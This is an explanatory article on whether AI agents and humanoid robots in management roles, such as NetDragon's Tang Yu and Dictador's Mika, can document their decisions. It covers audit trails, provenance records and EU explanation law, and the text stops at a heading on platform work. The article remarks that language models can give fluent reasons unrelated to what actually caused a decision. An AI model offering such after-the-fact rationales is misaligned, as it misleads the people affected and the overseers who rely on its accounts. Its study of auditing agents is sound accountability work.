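# Whether virtual agents and humanoid robots can show how they reached a management decision

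## Which management decisions do virtual agents and humanoid robots make today?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as email, search or a bank account. A virtual agent is an AI agent without a physical body, though it may have a human-looking figure on a screen. A humanoid robot has a body that looks and moves like a human's. Since 2022 a handful of companies, a sovereign wealth fund and one government have given such systems titles normally held by people, such as chief executive, board member and minister. Other organisations use AI agents without titles for management work such as approving forms or drafting reports. A few agents, such as the AI shop manager Luna, run a small business day to day.

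A management decision is a choice about an organisation's goals, money, staff, prices or operations that a human manager would otherwise make. People affected by one, such as a shareholder or an employee who loses a bonus, may want to know which data went into it, who or what checked the data, and why the organisation chose it over the alternatives. The public evidence on the systems with the most senior titles consists mostly of announcements and totals. As far as an outsider can tell from it, these systems make fairly small decisions.

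### How an AI agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in a text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open a spreadsheet or pay an invoice.

Ordinary software around the model supplies the rest. Suppose a shop wants an agent to set the price of a bag of coffee. The software sends the model a text containing standing instructions (keep the margin above 30%, ask before any change of more than 10%), the task and a list of tools. The model may return a finished answer, but at first it more often returns a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools, for example to fetch last month's sales. The software runs the request, adds the sales figures to the text and sends it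 back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

All the text for each round has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. Long tasks overflow it, and the software then cuts or summarises the older material. Many agents therefore also have a stored memory, where they save notes in files or a database outside the model and can fetch them days later. An agent can also pass parts of a large task to sub-agents. A sub-agent is a further run of a model with its own instructions and context window, and it usually returns a short result without most of the material it worked through.

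### The stages of a decision

A management decision has roughly eight stages. For the coffee they might run like this:

1. **Collecting data.** The agent fetches six months of sales, the supplier's latest invoice and the prices of two competitors.
2. **Checking it.** Does the invoice cover the same size of bag as last time? Are the competitors' prices current?
3. **Analysing it.** The agent estimates how many customers a higher price would drive away and what the shop would earn on the rest.
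4. **Forming options.** Keep the price, raise it by 5%, or look for a cheaper supplier.
5. **Choosing.** The agent settles on the 5% rise.
6. **Approving.** The owner agrees, or a rule allows the agent to go ahead alone because the change is small.
7. **Acting.** The new price goes into the till system.
8. **Reviewing.** A month later somebody compares actual sales with the estimate.

Real decisions return to earlier stages, and both people and machines skip stages, especially the second and eighth. Dividing decisions into stages is useful because "the AI decided" can refer to almost any stage. A system that collects figures for a human to act on contributes to the decision, but the human still makes the choice.

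Human approval of these decisions also varies. *Humanoid Robots in Managerial Positions* (Skubis and Wodarski, 2023) lists four forms of human oversight, taken from a 2020 European Commission white paper. A person may review each output before it takes effect, as with the rejection of a social security claim. The output may take effect at once, with a person able to intervene afterwards, as with credit card applications. A person may monitor the system while it runs and be able to stop it. Designers may also build in limits beforehand, such as making a driverless car stop in poor visibility. Only the first form requires a person to judge the particular decision before it takes effect, so a company that reports "human oversight" without naming the form leaves open whether anyone looked at the decision.

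### Tang Yu at NetDragon

NetDragon Websoft develops online games and classroom technology in Fuzhou, China, and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In August 2022 it named Tang Yu rotating chief executive of its subsidiary Fujian NetDragon Websoft. Tang Yu is a computer-generated woman that the company calls an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot".

Press coverage overstated Tang Yu's role. People Matters' *Ready to meet your AI boss?* presented Tang Yu as head of a $10bn firm with every executive duty expected of a human, and Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise*, placed it at the top of the parent company. NetDragon's *Annual Report 2022* shows that people still held the senior posts. It lists Zheng Hui as chairman and legal representative of Tang Yu's subsidiary, which under Chinese law means he acts on the company's behalf. Liu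 Luyuan is chief executive of the parent, in charge of overall management, and the duties of Wang Song, the chief product officer, include "major strategic recommendations and major decision making". The letter to shareholders from the chairman, Liu Dejian, covers games, classroom products and dividends and does not mention Tang Yu.

The clearest account of Tang Yu's work is Cheng's interview with Yu Le, who ran NetDragon's digital human programme. Tang Yu took over low-creativity work such as paperwork. When data showed that an employee had been working long hours or performing below par, Tang Yu would talk to the employee and send a report to that person's superiors. Of the stages, this covers collection and some analysis, and a human still makes the choice. The company also told Cheng that the AI team to which Tang Yu belongs managed 90% of leave reviews and had completed around 1,300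 internal rewards and demerits. These are closer to decisions, and a demerit matters to the employee who receives it. Yu Le said Tang Yu still needed to accumulate data for a long time before it could learn and make decisions independently.

When Tang Yu was appointed, Liu Dejian promised to build "an open, interactive and highly transparent management model" on its algorithms. NetDragon's later publications report the volume of work. When Tang Yu won a prize as China's best virtual employee, NetDragon (2024) credited it and its team with over 300,000 approval forms, nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and the mentoring of more than 40,000 colleagues annually. The company had given Cheng the same first two figures sixteen months earlier, so they may be old totals or yearly numbers that stayed level; the wording allows both. By August 2026 the company had shifted its emphasis from one figurehead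 to a workforce, and NetDragon (2026) reported AI employees in 269 roles with 35–40% of the workload.

None of these publications follows a single case. For any one of the 1,300 rewards and demerits, an outsider cannot learn which conduct the system registered, what rule or model turned it into a reward or demerit, whether a person signed it, or whether the employee could object. NetDragon may well hold such records, since software that processes approval forms ordinarily stores something about each one. Much of this work also looks easy to explain. If the system grants leave whenever the employee has days left and enough colleagues remain on duty, the company could explain nearly every leave decision by publishing that rule, but NetDragon has said too little about the software for outsiders to know whether it works that way. *China's NetDragon bets on AI to reshape global education with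 '3E' model* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Tang Yu appeared at an exhibition in August 2025 as a hologram connected to a large conversational model, still with the title of rotating chief executive. A conversational model can answer visitors in real time, but that does not make the system an AI agent with authority over anything.

### Why the share price is no evidence

Several accounts cite NetDragon's share price as proof that Tang Yu manages well. ThePrint, an Indian news site, repeated a claim from the newsletter The Hustle that the stock had outperformed the Hong Kong market since Tang Yu's appointment. Skubis and Wodarski, citing a technology website, write that Tang Yu raised the company's value by up to 10% within six months.

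Even if NetDragon's share price did rise after Tang Yu's appointment, other events may explain it. The company declared a special dividend of HK$0.50 a share that same month, and Doug Young of the business site Bamboo Works reports that its revenue had grown 26% in the first half of that year. Young was writing about a later fall, when investors sold the shares because the annual results showed that revenue had shrunk and profit had dropped sharply in the second half of 2022. According to Meta-Guide, a personal website that gives no references and so deserves some caution, the shares traded at 14 to 16 Hong Kong dollars at the appointment, peaked at about 23 during the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT, and were at 8 to 10 by April 2026. Crediting Tang Yu with the rise would also mean blaming it for the fall, and a system that reviews leave requests is unlikely to have caused either.

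Even a clean experiment showing that the appointment alone moved the share price would not help much, because investors might have been reacting to the publicity or to hopes of lower costs. If Tang Yu's decisions had earned the money, the profit would still not show how the system reached them, because careful analysis and a lucky guess can produce the same result. A share price is relevant at most to the last stage, reviewing.

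### Mika at Dictador

Mika is a robot that Hanson Robotics, the firm behind the talking robot Sophia, built for the rum maker Dictador. Dictador says the robot's contract dates from 30 August 2022 and its first working day was 1 September. Skubis and Wodarski list its duties, drawing on Dictador's website and a Reuters video interview. Mika is the official face of the brand and sits on the board, with responsibility for a project called Arthouse Spirits DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online body whose members steer it by votes that software records and carries out. Mika also speaks to the project's community, oversees a collection of rare rums worth more than US$50 million, identifies potential clients, and chooses artists to design bottles.

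Picking an artist is a modest management decision. Skubis and Wodarski report only that Mika's process relies on data analysis and the company's goals. They do not say which artists were considered or what the data were. They do say clearly that human executives still make the major decisions at Dictador.

Their article is the most direct academic comparison of the two appointments, but news stories about robot bosses could easily cite it for more than it can support. Its stated sources are official company websites, news articles, video interviews and reports. It had no decision records from either firm, so it compares what the companies and the press say about the two systems. Its claims also become stronger as it goes on. It first says Mika's role "might involve" a mix of emotional and strategic decisions, then says neither system has emotions, and a few paragraphs later says Mika's decision-making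 does involve both kinds of decision. It adopts the international standard's definition of a humanoid robot, which requires a body, head and limbs, but applies the term to Tang Yu, a figure on a screen. French television footage in the same article shows that anyone can play Tang Yu by putting on the equipment. The article's conclusion that both systems need human oversight is sensible, but it rests on general limits of machines rather than on observation of who oversees what at NetDragon or Dictador.

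Managers do a good deal besides making decisions. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic list of ten managerial roles, only four of which concern decisions: entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource allocator and negotiator. The others concern people (figurehead, leader, liaison) and information (monitor, disseminator, spokesperson). Mika is chiefly a figurehead and spokesperson. Tang Yu monitors and disseminates information, and allocates some resources when it handles leave.

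The same pattern appears in manager clone agents, Hu and colleagues' term for digital doubles that imitate a particular manager. Their examples include a 2021 avatar of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and experiments by the head of Zoom and others with doubles that present financial updates, attend meetings or answer routine questions from staff. Simpler assistants handle approvals and reports. How much such doubles will eventually decide is still guesswork. In six workshops held by Hu and colleagues, 23 managers and workers imagined a future with them, and both groups worried about accountability, among other concerns. Hu and colleagues also cite an April 2025 PwC survey of 308 American managers in which 79% said their companies already used AI agents, but that figure covers agents for every purpose.

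### Seats on boards and in a government

International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that a system called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer, a role that lets it offer analysis but not vote. The announcement described the system's duties, but boards ordinarily keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders do not see what advice it gives or whether any director follows it.

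Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of Kazakhstan, went further in October 2025 and gave its system, SKAI, a board seat with a vote. Formally, this is the strongest power of any appointment here, since a vote is itself a choice and can decide the outcome when the board is divided. The minutes should also record how SKAI voted, but a vote documents only the fifth stage, and the fund's announcement did not include an account of the data or analysis behind any vote.

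Diella began in 2025 as an assistant on the Albanian government's online services portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister for public procurement and said that decisions on tenders would pass to it step by step. However, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with a human. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight Diella would have. The announcement also offered nothing like the file a losing bidder would want on a tender, which would contain the bids, the scores, the reason for each score and the name of the official who confirmed the result.

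### Log, explanation and cause

If any of these organisations opened its files, a reader could find three different things in them. In the earlier coffee example, the agent raised the price by 5%.

An event log lists an agent's actions in time order, without the reasons for them. For example, it might record that the agent fetched the sales figures at 09:02, opened the supplier's invoice at 09:03, and entered a new price in the till system at 09:07. Even a complete and accurate log may not show why the agent raised the price by 5% rather than 8%. It also does not show whether the invoice affected the decision.

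An explanation gives the reason for a decision. If asked about the price, the agent might answer that the supplier now charges more, and that could be true. But a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision described to it, including one it had no part in, so a good explanation is only weak evidence that the reason it gives is correct. People also misreport their own motives.

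The cause of a decision is whatever made the difference to it, and a tester can look for it by changing an input and rerunning the decision. Suppose the tester substitutes last year's cheaper invoice and keeps everything else the same. If the price still goes up by 5%, the invoice alone did not make the difference, whatever the agent answered; perhaps a competitor's price did, or a line in the standing instructions. One test may not be enough, because the invoice and the competitor's price might each have been sufficient to produce the rise, and the tester would then have to remove both to see a change. Language models also often give different outputs for the same input, so a single rerun proves little and the tester has to compare many. The procedure also depends on somebody having kept the original invoice, sales figures and instructions in the form in which the agent received them.

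## What would a complete record of a management decision contain?

A decision audit trail records a decision's data, checks, options, reasons, approvals and actions in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct it. An event log covers little more than the actions. The organisation has to record the rest deliberately while the agent is working, because much of it soon disappears. Suppliers change their price lists, companies replace the model that runs an agent, and people who approved a proposal forget which figures they saw.

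### Whether to open on Mondays

An invented example gives an idea of how much a record needs to contain. A shop owner asks an AI agent whether to keep opening on Mondays. Her rule is to open if the margin on an average Monday (sales minus the cost of the goods) covers the day's wages. The margin is 45% of sales, and the wages are $150. The agent fetches the till data for the last eight Mondays. Sales total $3,360, or $420 a day, so the average margin is $189. This is $39 more than the wages, so the shop stays open on Mondays.

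Then the agent checks the data and finds that the till entered some receipts twice. The duplicates total $960. Without them, takings for the eight Mondays fall to $2,400, or $300 a day, and the margin falls to $135 a day. The shop loses $15 every Monday it opens, so it closes on Mondays.

A record without this check cannot explain the decision. Suppose it contains the original till data, the owner's rule and the decision to close. An outsider who repeats the calculation gets $189 against $150 and concludes that the shop should have stayed open. If the agent saved only the corrected data, the calculation leads to closing, but the saved data doesn't match the till. The outsider finds $960 missing and cannot tell whether the agent removed errors or real sales.

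Even a note that the agent removed $960 of duplicates would be incomplete, because the result depends on how the agent identified them. Two receipts with the same number are almost certainly copies, but two for the same amount in the same minute may come from two customers who each bought a coffee. If $300 of the removed sales turned out to be real, the average Monday would come to $337.50 and the margin to $151.88, and the shop should have stayed open. So the record needs the test for duplicates and the list of removed receipts, as well as the total.

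Arranged by the eight stages of a decision, a full record might look like this:

| Stage | What the record needs | In the Monday case |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Source, time and version of each input, with a stored copy | Till data for eight Mondays, fetched on 3 March at 09:02; the wage list; the accounts behind the 45% margin |
| Checking | Each test and its result; every exclusion and correction | The test for duplicates; a list of 64 receipts worth $960 |
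| Analysing | Formulas, inputs and results, before and after corrections | $420 and $189 at first; $300 and $135 after the check |
| Forming options | Every option considered | Open all day, open in the mornings only, close |
| Choosing | The rule or judgement, and why each other option lost | Margin must cover wages. All day: $135 against $150. Mornings: $63 against $75 |
| Approving | Who agreed, with what authority, after seeing what | The owner, at 11:40, with the corrected figures in front of her |
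| Acting | What changed, when, and through which tool | New hours on the website and in the staff rota |
| Reviewing | What followed, next to the original estimate | Weekly sales three months later, and whether Monday's customers now come on Tuesday |

For all eight stages, the record also has to identify the system that did the work by giving the version of the language model, the instructions it received and the tools it could use.

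### Entities, activities and agents

Computer scientists worked on records of this kind long before AI agents existed. In 2013, W3C, which sets standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model of provenance, meaning the recorded origin of a piece of data or a conclusion and the steps that produced it. *PROV-DM* sorts everything in such a record into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for another agent's actions. Agents include people, organisations and software of any sort, so the word has a wider meaning here than in "AI agent".

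In the Monday case, the till data and the decision to close are entities. Fetching the data and removing the duplicates are activities. The owner and the AI agent are both agents in W3C's sense, and the record can include the fact that the AI agent acted on the owner's behalf. W3C calls this delegation, and under its definition the owner keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the use of such a record with a blogger, Betty, who spots an apparent error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. With the provenance record, she can trace the article to the chart, the chart to a table of figures grouped by region, and the table to a government dataset and a list of regions, and she can look for the mistake at each step. She also learns that Derek grouped the figures and drew the chart on behalf of a company that makes charts.

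The model also treats every revision as a new entity, so the original till data and the corrected data have separate entries, linked by the activity of removing duplicates. Such a record has an obvious place between the two files for the check that decided the Monday case, so a reader can see if the check is missing.

PROV has two limits for recording decisions. First, recording that an activity used something doesn't show that the result depended on it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, and an AI agent may likewise open ten files but rely on two. The standard leaves it to whoever writes the record to say when one thing derives from another. Methods that link each claim to its evidence try to show which files the agent relied on. Second, PROV has no ready-made relation for a proposal that somebody considered and rejected. Its "alternate" relation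 connects two descriptions of the same thing, such as two versions of a web page. An organisation that wants rejected options in its PROV records has to add them through the extensions that the standard allows.

### From the data to the choice

Recording a data file's name and date is rarely enough, since the till's owner may correct the file a week later. The record also needs to show how the agent obtained each figure. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. The 45% margin would look the same in the calculation whether it came from the accounts, from an old note in the agent's stored memory, or from the model's guess at what is usual for a small shop.

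An agent's opinion of the data can also get mixed up with the data. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that labels each entry by its source, with observations as facts, the agent's own descriptions as assertions, and evaluators' judgements as signals. In one example, the log records three exceptions extracted from the case file as facts, and the agent's claim that there is one material issue and the company should go ahead as an assertion. Because the log keeps both, a reader can see that the summary does not match the file. But the label "fact" only shows where an entry came from, not whether it is true, so the till data with the duplicates would also have been logged as fact.

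An agent's record should state what each check compared and what it found. An entry such as "data validated: yes" is only a claim that somebody ran a check. Human auditors face the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. The background to *AS 1215*, the board's standard on audit documentation, explains that auditors should support completed and initialled steps with proper documentation in their working papers.

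*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record of a check that reversed a result, much as in the Monday case. Software diagnosing a fault in a piece of equipment first gave a sensor failure a score of 0.907 and a failed damper linkage 0.839. A human reviewer then rejected one argument, because its source excluded equipment with that serial number, and added another, that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score dropped to −1.016 and the linkage's did not change, so the linkage became the answer. The record contains both sets of scores, the reviewer's steps in order with a reason for each, a reference to the evidence as it stood at the time, and the final authorisation. The case is a demonstration with made-up data. It shows that a fairly short record can document a reversal, but busy reviewers might not fill one in so carefully.

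The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, separates the statement of reasons from the audit trail. The statement goes to the person affected. It should explain in plain English why the decision was better than the available alternatives, and it may leave out a complicated calculation. The audit trail should contain every element of the calculation, for anyone who asks. Officials may edit the statement to make it clearer, but users should not be able to alter the audit trail. This division suits a company just as well. If an employee loses her Monday shifts, she needs an explanation she can understand, and whoever investigates her complaint needs the full calculation.

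If the decision was made by applying a rule, the record needs the version in force at the time. The Ombudsman advises agencies to design systems that can still run earlier versions of their rules, because they sometimes have to process backdated decisions. The Ombudsman's guide also notes that publishing a rule does not show that the software applies it correctly, which is a further reason to store the calculation. If a person used judgement instead, the Ombudsman asks agencies to record that person's deliberations.

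Ordinary logs are most likely to lack the rejected options. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a "decision artifact" containing seven items: the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, all candidates, the selected plan, the rejected alternatives with the cause of each rejection, and the rationale. In the Monday case, the entry on opening only in the mornings would show that the agent considered this compromise and that the compromise would have lost $12 a day. Without that entry, the employee could reasonably suspect that nobody had thought of it.

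A complete record would also include disagreement. In an example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), one agent proposes a repair to a computer system, another evaluates the repair's impact, a third warns that outside text may contain hidden instructions, and a fourth checks whether company policy requires human approval. The decision record keeps the dissenting views along with the final recommendation, whereas a summary written afterwards would probably keep only the recommendation.

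### Approvals as records in their own right

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions in the development and use of a model, from its training data to its daily operation. Tamper-evident means that a reader can detect later changes. The trail links technical facts, such as data versions, settings and test results, with the people who owned, approved or limited the system.

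They say such a trail has five characteristics. It covers every stage, including handovers between organisations. Its entries are timestamped and in order. Nobody can change an entry without being detected. People with permission can search it. It also treats decisions as "first class objects", so an approval gets its own entry, with reasons and scope, instead of remaining in somebody's email.

These entries come in three types. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, somebody vouches for a statement, such as that the tests were complete. Each entry lists its owner, the reasons for it, the systems or data it applies to, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. The owner of the shop might approve the agent's use of the till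 data, waive for one month the rule that a bookkeeper must look at the figures first, and ask her bookkeeper to attest that the wage list is complete. If the agent had missed the duplicates, the waiver would be the first thing to read, because it would show who had removed the check that might have caught them.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instruction templates and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Many organisations keep this information in separate code logs, configuration files and emails. An audit trail would put it in one timeline, but the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

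Ojewale and colleagues ask for links between a model's outputs and later decisions, but most of their framework describes how an organisation built, released and changed a model. The shared fields for every entry identify the event, its time and type, the system, the actor, the model, the dataset and the deployment. Options and the reasons for rejecting them would have to go into a general field called "details". An organisation could therefore follow the scheme closely and still have no usable account of a single decision about opening hours. The evidence for the scheme is also early. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working library to show that developers can add an audit trail with little effort, but they leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use one to future research.

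Someone reading an approval also needs to know what the approver had seen. If the shop owner agreed at 09:30, before the check, to stay open, her approval does not cover the decision to close. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* handles this by attaching to each approval the exact set of information behind it. In its example, a junior employee approves a case with three exceptions on file. If a fourth turns up, the set changes, and software can detect that the approval is out of date.

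Authority may also be delegated more than once, as when the owner instructs an agent, the agent passes the work to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent changes the website. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record of the whole chain: the person or organisation where it began, every intermediary, and each step that narrowed what the next one could do. The record also identifies the policy clause that produced the decision, so that whoever wrote the clause can trace a disputed case back to it. If nobody exercises judgement in the individual case, Australian agencies should nominate a position, such as a department secretary, with ultimate responsibility for the result, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*.

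*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was. Ordinary approval forms usually omit the second of these. The same work cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough, but when nobody has approved an agent, it is unclear from the start who has authority over it.

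The record should continue after the action. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a chain of source data, recommendation, decision, action, effect and feedback. They insist on keeping recommendation, decision and execution separate, because an agent may recommend closing while the owner decides to stay open, or the owner may decide to close while the website still shows the old hours. The record should also keep the original estimate alongside the feedback. The shop expected to save $15 a week by closing. If the owner later finds that regular customers have moved to a competitor, she can tell which assumption failed only if the record shows that the agent treated Monday's sales as separate from the rest of the week.

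### Four tests of completeness

Because no list of fields fits every decision, it helps to test a record by what a reader can do with it. The PCAOB sets the standard by the reader. Audit documentation has to enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. Applied to a management decision, this leads to four questions about an outsider who has only the record:

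1. Can she find every input, in the version the agent received?
2. Can she repeat every calculation and get the same result?
3. Can she see which options the organisation rejected, and why?
4. Can she name who had the authority to make the decision?

Without the duplicate check, the Monday record fails on inputs if the agent kept only the corrected data, and on calculations if it kept only the original data. It may still pass on authority, because the owner's approval could be properly recorded. The public information about the appointments at NetDragon, Dictador and the other companies falls far short of passing.

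Some published definitions of a complete record are much narrower. *Faramesh* (2026) defines a record as complete if a reader without access to the agent's reasoning can rerun the permission check on the same inputs and confirm that nobody has altered the decision or its place in the sequence. Such a record is useful for showing that an agent stayed within its powers. But if the shop's agent had permission to change the opening hours, it could have closed the shop based on the wrong month's data and still produced a complete record in this sense.

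Chernov comes closest to measuring how complete a record is. He wrote six questions that an auditor might ask, including what else the system considered and whether a reader can derive the decision again. He then compared his decision artifact with the log of an ordinary checking program that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. The artifact contained answers to all six questions. The log contained answers to only two, which were whether the program admitted the request and the reasons for any rejections. In all ten cases, he could derive the choice again from the artifact alone.

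The result gives modest support to the case for recording alternatives. The decisions concerned technical rules for installing software, Chernov chose the questions himself, and a program that sees only one proposal could never have recorded the others. The artifact he prints also falls short of his own definition. It holds three of the seven contents in full and three in part, and it has no entry for the circumstances at the time. Its rationale is the selected option's name and a score of 2.00. An auditor can still answer all six questions from it, so the questions are easier to satisfy than the definition. Deriving the choice again here means picking the highest-scoring candidate that passed the policies. An auditor who did the same in the Monday case, with the uncorrected figures, would confirm that the shop should stay open.

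A sum is easy to repeat. A step in which a language model's output depended on several considerations is harder, since the model may answer differently next time. For such a step, the record needs the model's exact input and output text. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* describes rebuilding the state of a case from stored entries, without running the model again. The outsider then knows what the model originally produced, but she has to judge for herself whether the answer was sensible.

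The first test also conflicts with privacy. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs keep personal content to a minimum and favour summary data over raw text. But if only one person works on Mondays, the $150 in the record is that person's pay, and nobody can check the decision without it. Their design allows a partial solution: the general trail holds a redacted summary and points to a fuller log with stricter access. The outsider can then repeat the calculation only if the organisation lets her see the fuller log.

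### What even a complete record leaves out

A record can pass all four tests and still leave out options that nobody thought of and data that nobody collected. The shop could perhaps have opened on Mondays with a cheaper range of goods, or let a neighbour use the space. A list of rejected options shows how far the search went, but readers have to use their own knowledge to identify what is missing.

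The record also does not establish what caused the decision. Ojewale and colleagues state that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". If a fixed formula made the choice on Mondays, the corrected figures are strong evidence of the cause. But if a language model made it after also reading twenty pages of other material, somebody would have to rerun the decision with changed inputs to find the cause, as in the coffee example.

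The record also doesn't settle why the owner valued one goal above another. Her rule compares margin with wages and gives no weight to the pensioners who meet in the shop on Mondays or to the employee who needs the hours. The record can show that she set the rule and when, and she can add her reasons, perhaps that the shop has debts. Somebody could then ask why repaying the debts a little sooner is worth more than the Monday meetings. Eventually her only answer will be that she prefers one to the other, and more documentation will not turn that preference into a calculation. But the record can show the preference, so that people who disagree know they are arguing about the goal and not the till data.

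Reasons also tend to get lost when a rule becomes an instruction to a machine. *Who Can Say No?* observes that an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose" and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The shop owner may have meant her rule for one bad winter. If she never wrote that down, the agent will still apply the rule in June, and even a complete record of its decisions won't show what she intended.

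## What must an organisation be able to show by law?

The law requires much more of an organisation that dismisses somebody than of one that closes a shop. In the European Union, an employee who loses her job because of a computer's score can often demand an explanation. From July 2027, an employer in California that relies mainly on such a score will need a person to check it first. If a board closes a shop because an AI agent recommended it, the directors mainly need to show that they informed themselves before they agreed. None of these rules requires a record as full as the one in the Monday example.

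### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including some in employment. These are recruiting and selecting staff, deciding on working terms, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. The list does not include pricing coffee or setting a shop's opening hours.

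A listed system can avoid the classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider (the firm that develops the system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name) must document its reasons for claiming this exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, kept that duty. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. If Tang Yu worked in the EU, software that grants leave to anyone with days left might qualify for the exception, but reports on underperforming employees almost certainly would not.

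### Logs, oversight and explanations

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the purposes of these logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system once it is in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for employment systems, so a provider could probably satisfy Article 12 with an event log that doesn't record the options the system rejected.

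Article 19, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Other laws may require a different period, and data-protection law may limit how long an organisation can keep personal data.

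Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. According to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. But neither article requires an overseer to record why she agreed with a particular recommendation.

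Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, including a decision that a human made with the system's help. The deployer must explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

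### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It said it did so because delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The starting date of Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is less clear. The article is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, it concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no systems count as high-risk until then. That reading seems more practical, but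 a court may have to decide.

If a company puts a high-risk system into service before December 2027, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent might well count as such a change, but a simple scoring program that isn't redesigned could stay outside the Act for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

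Since 27 July 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, has been able to order certain companies to explain their AI systems and to keep data and documents. With some exceptions, these companies supply both an AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or belong to the same group as the model's supplier. A retailer that buys its agent from an unrelated supplier remains under national supervision.

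### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

For most employees in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 is more useful now. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person affected has explicitly consented. Under Article 15, that person can then obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

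The leading case on those words concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

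The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how they led to the result, so that she can contest it. A company must give this explanation however complex its system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

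The words "actually applied" matter for AI agents because the reason a language model gives afterwards may not be the one that led to the decision. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles the cheaper-invoice test in the coffee example. The judgment does not set out how a company should establish the principles behind a language model's output, where there may be no formula to look up.

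Article 22 may still apply when a manager signs whatever the agent recommends, although many companies would argue that the manager made the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The score in that case came from a separate company, so the situation is not quite the same when an employer uses its own agent.

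### Uber, Ola and platform work

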